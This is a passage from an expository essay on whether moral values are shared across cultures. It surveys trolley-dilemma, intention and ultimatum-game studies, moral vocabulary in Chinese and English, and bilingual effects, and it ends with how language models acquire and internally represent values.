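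The seven rules could therefore be universal without anyone inheriting them. The sums in the fruit example are the same whether the two people give way by instinct, learned to from their parents, or worked it out after a few fights. Every human group has relatives, rivals and things worth taking, so the shared problems are present wherever the rules are. A survey of existing societies can't separate the effects of these problems from the effects of a shared inheritance.

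The mathematics doesn't fully explain the agreement either. In the fruit example, a rule that whoever arrives *second* keeps the fruit would prevent fights just as well. If nearly every society favours the first possessor, something besides the need to avoid fights must explain that preference. People may have inherited it, since many animals also give way to whoever got there first, or it may arise because things are hard to take from someone who is already holding them. The case for inheritance is stronger for helping family, because selection for helping relatives works through genes, and other mammals look after their young without instruction.

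If shared problems are the main cause of shared values, people should value a rule more highly where its problem is more pressing. Words for heroism made up 0.78 per cent of the text on herding societies, compared with 0.38 per cent for each of two other groups, small-scale and intensive farmers. Thieves can steal cattle more easily than land, so a herder may need a reputation for fierceness. But the way people got their food accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in these scores, and nobody has checked whether the herders also had other things in common, such as religion or region. Curry et al. (2019) have since developed a questionnaire on the seven rules, so researchers could ask herders and farmers who share a language and a religion how important bravery is to them.

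## Experiments and surveys across societies

An ethnographic archive contains only what anthropologists chose to write down. Researchers who give people in many societies the same task can also measure how strongly they approve or condemn, which lets them distinguish agreement in direction from agreement in size. Societies agree in direction if people in each judge the same one of two acts to be worse, or accept the same excuse. They agree in size if the resulting difference in judgment is about equally large in each. Two societies can agree in direction on every comparison and still reach opposite verdicts on the same act.

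### Trolley dilemmas in 42 countries

In the largest comparison of moral dilemmas, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed the answers of 70,000 website visitors. Each visitor faced the switch, footbridge and loop dilemmas. In the loop, the bystander can send the trolley onto a side track that curves back towards the five people, and it stops only because it hits one person standing there. As in the footbridge dilemma, that person's death saves the five, but the bystander doesn't have to push anyone.

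In all 42 countries, participants were most willing to sacrifice one person in the switch dilemma (81 per cent on average across countries), less willing in the loop dilemma (72 per cent) and least willing in the footbridge dilemma (51 per cent). Because this order is so widespread, Awad and colleagues think it probably comes from basic mental processes rather than local norms.

The levels varied much more. People in China and Japan were far less willing to sacrifice anyone than people in the United States, and Asian countries also differed widely from one another. The drop between the loop and the footbridge was bigger in some countries than in others, even among countries with thousands of answers, where chance differences should have been small.

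The footbridge average is so close to 50 per cent that a modest difference in level can reverse the majority's verdict, as these invented figures show.

| Act | Society A: approve | Society B: approve |
|---|---|---|
| Throw the switch | 80% | 70% |
| Divert to the loop | 70% | 60% |
| Push the man | 55% | 45% |

Both societies rank the acts in the same order, and approval is 10 points lower in B for every act. Yet most people in A approve of pushing the man, while most people in B condemn it.

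The opposite verdicts make the societies look further apart than they are, because someone from A is almost as likely to agree with a person from B as with another person from A. Two people picked at random from A would give the same answer about the footbridge 50.5 per cent of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), while one person from A and one from B would do so 49.5 per cent of the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45).

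A minority in each country could also produce the common order. If everyone who would push the man would also throw the switch, the observed averages imply that 30 per cent of people would throw the switch but not push the man.

Awad and colleagues tried to explain each country's willingness to throw the switch by how easily people there can find new friends and partners. Willingness was higher where this is easier, with a correlation of 0.67. People tend to distrust someone who endorses sacrificing a person, so those who can't easily replace their friends have a reason not to express that view, and perhaps not to hold it. But researchers had shown this distrust only in Western countries, and the correlation came mostly from Asian countries.

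*Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* (Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser, 2016), a smaller study with more cases, compared 327 Russians with 332 people from English-speaking countries on 30 dilemmas. Both groups judged harm worse when someone caused it by acting rather than by failing to act, when it was a means rather than a side effect, and when it involved physical contact. The Russians were less accepting of sacrifice overall. This gap appeared only among men, but the statistical test gave no firm evidence that it differed between the sexes.

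### Villages in Nicaragua and Papua

Everyone in these studies could read and use the internet. In *Small-scale utilitarianism*, Winking and Koster (2021) took the dilemmas to a village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito farmers in Nicaragua. In the switch dilemma, 93.5 per cent would sacrifice one person, and 78.1 per cent would do so in the footbridge dilemma. They also invented a version with stampeding cattle, which the villagers could picture more easily. In that version, 93.9 per cent would close a gate to send the herd towards one man, and 62.1 per cent would push a man off a fence into its path. Nearly all these figures are higher than the corresponding figures for any of the 42 countries.

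There was weaker evidence for the usual finding that people judge using a device more acceptable than pushing someone. Only the cattle version showed a statistically reliable difference between the two. When 120 villagers later rated the bystander's decision from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), throwing the switch averaged 3.70 and pushing the man 3.64. With about 60 answers to each case, the study could easily have missed a small difference, but it did not find the large one that earlier studies had found with ratings.

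The villagers also made no distinction between causing a death and letting it happen. In one case, a bystander saves five pedestrians from a speeding truck by calling another man into its path. In another, he fails to warn a man who is already walking into the truck's path. Villagers rated the two about equally good. Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser had earlier found that people in a Maya community in Mexico didn't distinguish such cases either, though they rated both as bad. These findings challenge the theory of an inborn moral grammar, which treats this distinction as universal.

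Some of the villagers' answers were unstable. Among those who took part in two rounds of the first study, the share who refused to sacrifice anyone rose from 8.5 to 27.7 per cent. The villagers' comments in the later study are more informative than the percentages. One person said that burying five people would be a lot of work for the community, another that the Mayangna are few and can't spare five, and a third that many children would be left without fathers. These are all reasons for saving the greater number, but a student in Los Angeles would be unlikely to think of them.

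Piotr Sorokowski and colleagues found the opposite extreme among the Yali of Papua, in Indonesia, who rarely chose to sacrifice one man for five. Winking and Koster explain that many Yali feared revenge from the dead man's relatives. A Yali man who refuses to push may therefore be weighing the consequences, as the Mayangna farmers in Nicaragua do, while a European may give the same answer for a different reason, believing that killing is wrong whatever follows. The Yali and the Mayangna may reach opposite answers by reasoning similarly about different circumstances.

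### Accidents and excuses

Most people in industrial societies think it worse to hurt someone deliberately than by accident. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested 322 people in ten societies to see whether this holds elsewhere. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or farmers. The other two samples came from Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in western Ukraine.

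Participants heard about a man who struck someone, poisoned a well, took another person's bag or ate forbidden food. In some versions he did it on purpose or had a motive for it, and in others he did it by accident or had a reason to avoid it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much he deserved punishment and what others would think of him.

Across all ten societies, intention or motive multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by about five. If an accident had an even chance of being rated above a certain level, the same act done on purpose would have a five-in-six chance. The increase varied widely by act, from 20-fold for theft and 7-fold for poisoning to only 1.5-fold for the forbidden food.

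Intention affected moral judgments most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and it had no reliable overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or on Yasawa Island in Fiji. The effect mostly ran in the same direction across societies, but in some it was close to zero, even for poisoning a well.

A second set of stories gave the man who struck someone an excuse. All ten societies judged him much less harshly if he was defending himself, or if the other man stood between him and a bucket he needed to put out a fire. People in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa also largely excused him if he had a history of mental illness or wrongly thought he was breaking up a fight. On Yasawa, neither excuse made any difference. No society excused him for believing that it is good to toughen up weak people by hitting them.

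Barrett and colleagues conclude that a person's reasons matter to some moral judgments in every society, but matter to most judgments about harm only in some societies. The two excuses that everyone accepted involve things a bystander can see, such as a knife or a fire, unlike a mistaken belief. People on Yasawa may therefore have excused the man because of his situation, without considering what was in his mind.

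The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubted that the results showed even this much. He pointed out in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment* (Cognition and Culture) that the Yasawans had judged all four acts equally mildly, whether intentional or not, and suggested that they may have thought pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper way to answer. He added that the theft in the story took place between strangers, whereas nearly all Yasawans know one another and consider it more acceptable to steal from a tourist resort than from a fellow villager. Clark Barrett replied that differences in interpretation might explain "some, much, or all of the variance".

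Sperber's suggestion can't be the whole explanation, because the Yasawans used the scale to distinguish self-defence from an unprovoked blow. But it is a serious objection to comparing their average rating with the Los Angeles average as though both groups had answered the same question.

### Societies that avoid talk of other minds

In parts of the Pacific, including the area around Yasawa, people say that nobody can know what is in another person's mind, or that one shouldn't guess. Some research on deaf signers suggests that talk about thoughts teaches children to take them into account. If so, children who hear little of this talk might grow up to judge actions by their results.

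Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, review later work, including a 2019 study in which Rita McNamara and colleagues compared indigenous Fijians on Yasawa with Fijians of Indian descent and with North Americans. The Yasawans judged accidental harm more harshly than either of the other groups. But when the experimenters first directed people's attention to thoughts, the Yasawans' judgments changed the most. The Yasawans evidently could consider a person's thoughts when judging their actions, but seem not to do so by default.

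The anthropologist Alan Rumsey studied conversations among the Ku Waru of Papua New Guinea, who also say that other minds are unknowable. Ku Waru parents and children mention particular beliefs and desires much less often than North American families do, but they talk about lying and deceit much more often. In legal disputes, people remind each other that only God knows why someone acted. Rumsey thinks that such remarks express distrust of what people claim about their own intentions, which would require a good deal of thought about other minds.

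People also disregard intention for some wrongs but not others. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) describes communities in Madagascar where people expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related. The same people distinguish breaking a neighbour's bucket by accident from breaking it on purpose. American adults tend to ignore intention when they judge whether a driver broke the speed limit.

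The ten-society data don't quite support Barrett and Saxe's conclusion from such cases that context matters more than society. On the original statistical measure, the effect of intention varied about as much between societies (0.26) as between the four acts (0.25). The larger figure they cite (0.64) concerns how bad each society considers each act, whether intentional or not. The evidence does count against the idea that some peoples cannot take intentions into account.

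Shared circumstances may explain part of the difference. Cameron Curtin and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people excused accidents and mistakes less in societies with tighter kinship bonds. Where whole families pay or receive compensation for a death, the killer's intent may matter less than restoring peace. The data cover ten societies, which is too few to show that kinship is the cause.

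### Wrongs that happened long ago or far away

The experiments above tested what people condemn, but not how far their condemnation extends. In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (2015), Fessler, Barrett and colleagues read seven short stories to 237 adults in California, Storozhnitsa and five small-scale societies. The men in the stories committed serious wrongs, such as beating a wife without provocation, cheating a stranger at market and raping a woman. On average, 95 per cent of participants called each act bad or extremely bad, which is about as much agreement on a verdict as any cross-cultural study has found.

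The researchers then asked how bad the act would be if a local authority had said it was "not bad", if it had happened long ago, and if it had happened far away in another society. People in all seven societies judged it less bad if it had happened long ago or far away. The authority's approval had the same effect in four societies, with weaker signs of it in the other three.

Elliot Turiel's theory implies that neither distance nor authority should make such acts seem less wrong. Fessler and colleagues offer an evolutionary explanation for the contrary result. They suggest that condemning a neighbour can deter him and improve one's own reputation, while condemning a distant stranger does neither. But all participants heard the changes in the same order, straight after giving their first rating, and some may have thought the researcher was repeating the question because a different answer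 was expected. They may also have assumed that an act had another meaning, or a better excuse, in a place they knew nothing about.

If the result is sound, societies share a way of judging that reduces agreement between them. When people everywhere judge distant wrongs less harshly, villagers in Fiji and Ukraine will each judge a local theft more harshly than one in the other country. The two travellers at the roadside market did not have this problem because both were standing in front of the girl.

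### Dividing money

Games played for real money can show how much people will give up for their values, which hypothetical stories can't. In 2005, Joseph Henrich and colleagues published results from 15 small-scale societies whose members had played the ultimatum game and similar games. People in none of the societies behaved as though they cared only about their own earnings. But average offers varied widely, from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru to more than half among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia.

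Societies differed even in which offers second players refused. Machiguenga players almost never refused a low offer. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea sometimes refused offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there puts a person in the giver's debt. When Orma herders in Kenya played a game that involved contributing to a common fund, they recognised it as *harambee*, their usual way of collecting money for something like a new school.

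Offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and where they depended more on cooperation outside the family. An individual's wealth, age or sex did not consistently predict how they played. This suggests that people learn a norm from their community, rather than each becoming fairer by going to market. In a study published in 2010, Henrich's group found the link with markets again in a second set of societies.

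People who buy food from strangers may need a rule for dealing fairly with them, an explanation also proposed in the study of the children's inequity game. But markets usually arrive along with schools, churches and a national language, and people could learn the rule from any of these. Communities that already treated strangers fairly might also have found it easier to start trading. These games therefore support shared circumstances as a cause of agreement, but they don't rule out shared talk.

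### Lists and rankings of values

Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues (2018) asked more than 600 people at eight field sites, including foragers, herders and wage workers, to list what makes a person good or bad. In most surveys researchers choose the acts that people judge, but here participants could mention anything, and what many of them mentioned early is probably important to them. The lists dealt largely with how people treat one another. The participants also played a game in which they could cheat in favour of themselves or their community. Those who had listed honesty or dishonesty were only slightly more inclined to follow the rules, so agreeing about what is good did little to make people behave alike.

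Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi (2001) compared how people in different countries rank ten broad values. They used roughly representative samples from 13 countries, and samples of teachers and students from more than 50. Benevolence, or caring for the people one is close to, came at or near the top almost everywhere, along with independence of thought and concern for everyone's welfare. Power, tradition and excitement came near the bottom. In 83 per cent of the samples, the ranking correlated at 0.8 or higher with the average ranking.

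Results from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire seem to show much less agreement. According to PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures*, researchers gave the revised version to 3,902 people in 19 countries. Endorsement of purity varied most with culture and was higher in less Western and less industrialised societies. This is compatible with Schwartz and Bardi's findings, because they compared the order of values within each country, not how strongly people in different countries endorse a single value. People in two countries can both rank kindness above purity even if those in one country endorse purity far more strongly.

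People with different opinions may still agree about the reasons for them. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* (2021) found that samples from the United States, Britain, Israel and Brazil agreed on which kinds of moral argument apply to which opinions. All four countries have had long exposure to the same religions and much the same political debates.

### Translated tasks and educated samples

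Researchers usually check a translation by having a second person translate it back into the original language, as Awad's and Winking's teams both did. This catches mistakes, but it doesn't show that "bad" is equally severe in both languages, or that people in both places would call the same acts bad. A difference in severity would distort comparisons of an effect's size much more than comparisons of its direction. If the local word for "very bad" is milder than the English one, people will use it more readily for every act, but the order of the acts will stay the same. Bilingual people also sometimes answer a dilemma differently in their second language, so even a perfect translation may not affect every reader the same way.

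Some survey questions contain assumptions that translation cannot remove. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* lists draft items for the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire, including one about inequalities of income "among citizens" and another about whether everyone should have free health care. A herder with no wage and no nearby clinic can answer these, but he would be giving an opinion about a society other than his own.

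Explaining a task thoroughly creates another problem, because participants may not all hear the same words. The Nicaraguan villagers asked many questions about the trolley, and Winking and Koster's assistant had to answer them. He was trained to say that one man "would die" and five "would not die", and to avoid "killed" and "saved". If he had only read the script, every participant would have heard the same words, but fewer would have understood them.

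"WEIRD" in the title stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, a label that Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan gave to the people psychologists usually study. Adding countries to a study doesn't necessarily add other kinds of people. *High economic inequality is linked to greater moralization* uses moral judgments from 6,665 people in 35 countries, but the researchers recruited them through universities, and their average age was under 22. Of the visitors to Awad's website who described themselves, 75 per cent were men, 75 per cent were under 32 and 73 per cent had been to college.

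Such samples probably exaggerate agreement, because students in Lagos and Lima have read some of the same books and seen some of the same films, and many can talk to each other in English. The trolley results fit this explanation, since the order that held in all 42 countries was much weaker in a single Nicaraguan village. Studies of small-scale societies avoid this problem, but Barrett and colleagues tested an average of about 32 people in each society, too few to measure how much members of the same village disagree. Those people also had to interpret strange stories told by or on behalf of foreign visitors, which could make societies look more different than they are.

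## Moral words, translation and bilingual speakers

Researchers who ask people in two countries whether an act is immoral must choose a word for "immoral" in each language. If the two words cover different acts, that difference in meaning can look like a difference in values. Any influence of language on values should also be easiest to find in moral vocabulary.

### What Chinese and English speakers call immoral

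Dictionaries translate "immoral" into Chinese as *bu daode*. *Immorality East and West* (Buchtel, Guan and colleagues, 2015) checked this with 47 bilingual students in Hong Kong. Fifteen of the 16 students asked for a translation wrote *bu daode*, and all 31 asked to choose between it and a word closer to "evil" chose it. The researchers then ran three studies, with 609, 480 and 443 participants.

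In the first study, students in Vancouver, Melbourne, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing gave examples of what a "really immoral" person does. Killing was among the ten most common answers in Canada and Australia. Students in Shanghai and Beijing gave more than 600 examples, and only one was killing. They more often mentioned uncivil behaviour, such as spitting in the street.

In the second study, new groups of students all read the same list of 26 acts and labelled each one "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" or "not wrong at all". In Beijing, 70 per cent called spitting in the street immoral, compared with 11 per cent of the Canadians and Australians. Only 42 per cent in Beijing called killing a person immoral, compared with 81 per cent of the Westerners.

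In the third study, Chinese and American participants also rated how harmful and how uncivilized each act was. The table shows how closely a group's average ratings of the 26 acts matched the percentage who called each act immoral. A perfect match would be 1, and no relationship would be 0.

| Rating | Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| Incivility | 0.75 | 0.83 |

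Americans used "immoral" mostly for harmful acts, and Chinese participants used *bu daode* mostly for uncivilized ones.

### Different values or different boundaries

Nobody in the Beijing sample called killing acceptable. The 58 per cent who didn't call it immoral all chose "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word", so the figures don't show that students in Beijing care less about murder. Buchtel (2023), in *Moral disciplining provides a satisfying explanation for Chinese lay concepts of immorality*, explains that people in China consider violent crime too bad for the word *budaode*, and that such crime has historically been a matter for law rather than virtue. Similarly, English speakers wouldn't call a massacre "naughty", even though they condemn it.

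Chinese and American ratings of harmfulness also correlated at 0.80, so the two groups largely agreed about which acts do the most harm. This agreement is partly about facts, and it doesn't show that both groups care equally about harm.

There is more evidence that people's reasons differ. In later studies, Buchtel and her colleagues asked Americans and Chinese people how they would explain to a child why various acts were wrong. Americans repeatedly cited harm, even for disgusting acts, which they said harmed the person doing them. Chinese participants talked more about character, saying for instance that an act was disrespectful or impolite. People in Hong Kong cited disrespect most often, even for harmful acts. They may only have been repeating what adults there usually tell children. But if they meant it, they might object strongly to an insult that hurts nobody, while an American who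 cares mainly about harm would not object.

The word itself can't explain all of the difference in labelling. Students in Hong Kong and Beijing read the same written phrase, but the percentages who called an act immoral differed between the two cities by 15 points on average, so people can evidently share a moral word and still apply it to different acts. Hong Kong differed from the Western sample by 14 points, and Beijing by 26. Buchtel and colleagues attribute Hong Kong's middle position to its mixed Chinese and Western heritage.

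Perhaps another Chinese word would translate "immoral" better than *bu daode*. Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018), in *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, asked people in the United States, China and Lithuania to list acts that were immoral (*bu daode* in Chinese) or "uncultured" (*bu wenming*). Seven of the ten most common acts on the *bu daode* list were also in the top ten for *bu wenming*, and being loud in public, littering and spitting topped both lists. The two American lists had only stealing in common, and the two Lithuanian lists shared three acts.

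The researchers then tried *bu lunli*, which some academics use for "unethical". People listed insults, fights, adultery and failing in one's duty to parents, and only two of the ten most common acts matched the American list for "immoral". The closest match was *bu hefa*, which means "illegal". Killing, stealing, cheating and rape were in the top five on both that list and the American one.

Dranseika and colleagues conclude that *daode* does not translate "moral", and that Chinese has more distinct categories for public conduct, personal relationships and law. Their evidence supports this conclusion about vocabulary, but it is weaker evidence about values, because people list what comes to mind first. Someone asked to name birds will probably think of a robin before an ostrich, even though they know an ostrich is a bird.

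A better test of values would avoid the disputed words. The same researchers report such a test in another study, then under review, in which participants judged descriptions of offences. Chinese participants still treated breaches of convention as moral matters more often than Americans did. If that result holds up, people in the two countries differ in how seriously they take public manners as well as in the words they use for them. This wouldn't show that the vocabulary caused the difference, since a concern with manners could have shaped the vocabulary instead.

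### Universal words and the missing word for "fair"

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka thinks a few moral words have exact equivalents in every language. She looks for meanings so simple that no definition could make them clearer, then checks whether every language has a word or phrase for each. She began with 14 such meanings in 1972, and she and her colleagues settled on 65 in 2014 (Wierzbicka, 2021, *“Semantic Primitives”, fifty years later*). They define all other words by combining these, so that speakers of any language can understand a definition without first learning the assumptions built into English.

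"Good" and "bad" are on Wierzbicka's list, but "right", "wrong" and "fair" are not. Speakers of other European languages mostly use their words for "good" or "true" where English speakers use "right". Wierzbicka (2002), in *Right and wrong*, traces the English word back to "straight" and suggests that the Reformation encouraged people to contrast it with "wrong". She therefore objects when scientists assume that everyone has these concepts. Wierzbicka (2007), in *Moral sense*, argues that Marc Hauser, a proponent of an inborn moral grammar, interpreted human nature through English concepts when he wrote of a "universal sense of right and wrong". Her criticism of his phrase is fair, but it doesn't weaken his evidence, because people could draw his distinctions between intended harm and side effects by calling one act worse than another.

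Wierzbicka gives a more elaborate definition of "fair". When people do things together, they know they can't do some things to one another, because these would be bad for the others. "That's not fair" means that somebody has done something of this kind. She thinks no other language has a single word with this meaning.

In 2009 the economist Bart Wilson suggested that if some languages have no word for "fair", the concept of fairness may not exist everywhere. Language Log's *No word for fair?* follows the ensuing argument. The journalist James Surowiecki objected that people in many countries play the ultimatum game in similar ways. Wilson replied that average offers vary from 26 to 48 per cent of the money. He also mentioned that researchers can move Americans' average offers between 28 and 44 per cent just by changing the game's setup, so most of the wider range can appear without any change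 of language. The linguist Mark Liberman, who wrote the post, had seen no believable evidence that differences between languages affect how people play.

Showing that a language lacks a word is hard. Two Swedish readers of the post disagreed about whether *rättvis* means exactly "fair" or is closer to "just". A Slovenian reader thought *pošten* was an almost perfect equivalent of "fair", but added that children in Slovenia also shout "To ni fer!", using *fer*, a word borrowed from English.

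People can object to unequal shares without having the English word, as children in Mexico, Senegal and Peru did in the inequity game. Refusing a *larger* share fits Wierzbicka's claim better, because schools use English in all three countries where children came to do this (the United States, Canada and Uganda). But three societies are very few, and Finnish five-year-olds also refused to keep more than their share.

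In *On Folk Conceptions of Mind, Agency and Morality*, Wierzbicka (2006) answers the general objection that people may have a concept without a word for it. Nobody can prove that such a concept doesn't exist, she says, so whoever claims that it does must supply the evidence. The children's behaviour seems to be such evidence, at least for a concern about getting less than someone else. She could reply that resenting a small share is much simpler than appealing to rules that everybody accepts. Liberman points out that her view allows all social mammals to have some concept of fairness, but then her claim is only that English has a convenient word for one version of a widespread idea.

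Her defence of the list supports the same conclusion. Some linguists say that Warlpiri, an Aboriginal language of Australia, has no word for "part", which is one of the 65 meanings. She answers that Warlpiri speakers can still express the idea by saying that a body has a head, arms, legs and "many others". If they can do without a word for "part", speakers of languages with no word for "fair" can presumably express that idea in a sentence or two.

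Wierzbicka also proposes writing a charter of global ethics in her universal vocabulary, with principles such as "It is bad if people want to do bad things to other people". A supporter and an opponent of the death penalty could both accept that principle and still disagree about whether executing a murderer is a bad thing to do to him.

### The footbridge in a foreign language

Researchers who study bilingual people can change the language without changing anyone's upbringing. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) gave people the footbridge dilemma in either their native language or a foreign one. Discover's *Using a Foreign Language Could Affect Moral Judgement* reports that 20 per cent would push the man when they read the dilemma in their native language, compared with 33 per cent in a foreign language.

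UChicago News' *Using a foreign language changes moral decisions* describes a comparison of 397 native Spanish speakers who had learned English and 328 native English speakers who had learned Spanish. The comparison included the switch dilemma, in which the language made no difference and more than 80 per cent would divert the trolley.

People's choices in the dilemma depended on whether its language was foreign to them. If Spanish itself made people more willing to push, native English speakers would push more often in Spanish and native Spanish speakers would push less often in English, so the two changes would tend to cancel out. The effect comes from a speaker's relation to a language rather than from the meanings of its words, so it can't explain why a language model, which has no native language in this sense, might answer differently in Spanish and English.

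Costa and colleagues think a foreign language produces a weaker emotional response. Children learn their first language while adults comfort and scold them, and most people learn a foreign one in a classroom. In 2003 Catherine Harris and colleagues found that native speakers of Turkish had stronger skin responses to childhood reprimands in Turkish than in English.

Janet Geipel, Constantinos Hadjichristidis and Luca Surian proposed in 2015 that a foreign language instead makes the norms people learned as children less accessible. They found the usual effect on the footbridge dilemma, but participants' reports of their distress did not explain it. In other experiments, people were more lenient in a foreign language about taboo acts that hurt nobody, such as consensual incest. Weaker disgust could also explain this leniency, so the two accounts are hard to separate.

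Another possible explanation is that people understand a foreign language less well. Those who don't follow the story might answer at random, which would push any percentage towards 50. To raise approval from 20 per cent to 33, a proportion *r* of the readers would have to guess, where 0.2(1 − *r*) + 0.5*r* = 0.33, so *r* is about 0.43. But if 43 per cent also guessed in the switch dilemma, approval there would drop from 80 per cent to about 67, and it didn't drop. Random guessing is therefore a poor explanation, although readers might understand the numbers and still picture the man on the bridge less vividly.

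Sayuri Hayakawa and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in 2017 by adding dilemmas in which harming someone would not produce the better outcome. Someone who cares about total welfare should reject the harm in those cases, while someone who follows a rule against harm should reject it in every dilemma. Using a foreign language weakened people's resistance to harm but did not make them care more about total welfare. The next year, Rafał Muda and colleagues found that it weakened both resistance to harm and concern for total welfare, which is closer to what poor comprehension would produce. Neither result suggests that people reason better in a foreign language.

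Meta-analyses by Riccardo Circi and colleagues in 2021 and Nicola Del Maschio and colleagues in 2022 found that the effect exists on average but is fairly small. It may disappear when the second language has become familiar. Franziska Čavar and Agnieszka Tytus found no effect among Croatian speakers who had settled in Germany and used German every day. Alexandra Dylman and Marie-France Champoux-Larsson found it when Swedes read dilemmas in French but not in English, which they hear often.

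### A language border and a future tense

Laws and incomes usually change at the same borders as languages. Switzerland is a useful exception, because the border between its German-speaking and Romance-speaking areas runs through some cantons. In 2011 Beatrix Eugster and colleagues compared how neighbouring towns on either side had voted in national referendums on social insurance. Residents of the French-, Italian- and Romansh-speaking towns were much more willing to expand it than their German-speaking neighbours, though the same national laws applied to both.

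Eugster and colleagues checked whether German speakers relied more on help from family and friends, but the differences were too small to explain the votes. They thought that ideology and separate media might contribute. People in Lausanne and Zurich read different newspapers and watch different television, so they follow separate political debates. The voting gap is good evidence that sharing a language can lead people to share political values, though it doesn't show that French grammar itself increases support for state pensions.

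English speakers usually have to mark the future, as in "it will rain tomorrow", while German speakers can say the equivalent of "it rains tomorrow". In 2013, Keith Chen suggested that marking the future makes it feel more distant, so people care less about it. He compared households in the same country with similar incomes, education and religion, and found that speakers of languages like German were 31 per cent more likely to have saved money in a given year.

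Chen's analysis treated languages as independent of one another, although related languages such as German, Dutch and Swedish share much of their grammar, and their speakers much of their culture, through common ancestry. This is another case of Galton's problem. In 2015 Seán Roberts, James Winters and Chen corrected for it and found a weaker correlation, which remained statistically significant in some tests but not in the strictest. They recommended experiments instead of more comparisons of this kind.

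A study from Merano, an Italian city where German and Italian speakers live side by side, comes closer to isolating the effect of language. Matthias Sutter and colleagues reported in 2018 that German-speaking schoolchildren there were about 16 percentage points more likely than Italian-speaking ones to wait for a larger reward. The children shared a city, but they had different parents and mostly different schools. Differences in how much their families valued patience could have produced the gap even if the future tense had no effect.

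### Disagreement within one language

Surveys show that Americans who grew up speaking the same language disagree about many moral questions, which suggests that a common vocabulary is not enough to produce common values. About half of the Americans Gallup polls say that abortion is morally acceptable, and most of the others say that it is morally wrong. In 2009 Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek found that, when answering the same questions in English, American liberals gave much more weight to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity, while conservatives weighed all five more evenly.

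Wierzbicka's definition of "fair" helps to explain how people can share a moral word and still disagree. It refers to things that people can't do to one another but doesn't specify what those things are. One American may say that it is fair for the rich to pay a higher rate of tax, and another that it is fair for everyone to pay the same rate. Both are using the word correctly. Their disagreement is about taxation, so a better definition of "fair" wouldn't reduce it.

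Values can also change greatly while the language stays much the same. In 2001, 40 per cent of Americans told Gallup that gay or lesbian relations were morally acceptable, and by 2024, 64 per cent did. No change in English grammar or in the meaning of "acceptable" could plausibly explain the rise. Conversation may well have contributed, since many people learned during those years that a friend or relative was gay, usually from that person.

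## What language models show about values learned from text

Everyone in the studies so far had a human body and grew up among other people, so their values could have come from sources other than language. A language model comes closer to isolating the effect of language, because developers train it mainly to predict text and it has no hunger, parents or playmates. When its judgments match people's, text was evidently enough to learn them, though people may be drawing on something that text leaves out when they judge differently.

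### How a model comes to express values

A modern chatbot learns in stages, and only the prediction of text comes close to learning from language alone.

1. Developers give the model a passage and have it assign a probability to every possible next word. A program then adjusts the numbers inside the model so that the word that really came next becomes more probable. The penalty for each word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. If a story reads "He kicked the sleeping dog, which was cruel", a model that gave "cruel" a probability of 0.1 incurs a penalty of 2.3, and one that gave it 0.5 incurs 0.7.
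2. To keep the penalty low over a vast library, the model has to track which acts writers call cruel. But it also learns to continue a tyrant's speech as well as a sermon, so it doesn't yet favour either.
3. People write good answers to sample requests, and developers train the model to imitate them.
4. People compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model so that it produces more of the kind they preferred. In some systems another model makes the comparisons, using principles that people have written down.

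The written answers and the comparisons complicate the test, because the people who supply them have bodies and childhoods. Even a modest amount of human feedback can add a good deal. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini how strongly people experience various things through each sense and part of the body. They then compared which words had similar ratings from the model with which had similar ratings from people. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the model scored 0.19 before training on human ratings of 2,358 English words and 0.72 afterward.

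Training on Dutch ratings also raised the score for English words to 0.58, so the model had learned more than a list of English answers. But when the team presented the training material as questions and answers, the model's ratings barely improved. Feedback seems to supply missing knowledge mainly for tasks that resemble the training.

A chatbot's human-like answers therefore can't be credited to text alone. To find out what text contributes, researchers would have to test models before they are trained on feedback, but most of the studies below tested them afterwards.

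### Schwartz's circle inside a model

In Shalom Schwartz's theory, the ten values that his surveys measure form a circle. Benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) are neighbours because the same action often serves both. Benevolence and achievement lie on opposite sides because pursuing one tends to get in the way of the other.

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, looked for this arrangement inside three fairly small models.

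1. They collected 26,334 opening messages from real conversations with chatbots, all relevant to Schwartz's values. Each model answered them once without special instructions and once with an instruction to prioritise a particular value.
2. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, sorted the answers by whether they expressed that value.
3. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers (3,584 of them in one of the models). The researchers averaged these lists over the answers that expressed the value and subtracted the average for the answers that didn't. They call the result a value vector, and it amounts to a direction in which the model's internal state shifts when its answers express the value.
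4. For each value, they extracted what the directions from the two kinds of answer had in common. They then rotated and rescaled the ten results to fit Schwartz's circle as closely as possible.

The directions affect what a model writes. Adding them to the internal state of one model raised its average scores for the ten values on Schwartz's questionnaire by about two points on a six-point scale. Directions extracted from English conversations also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, so they don't depend on the grammar of one language.

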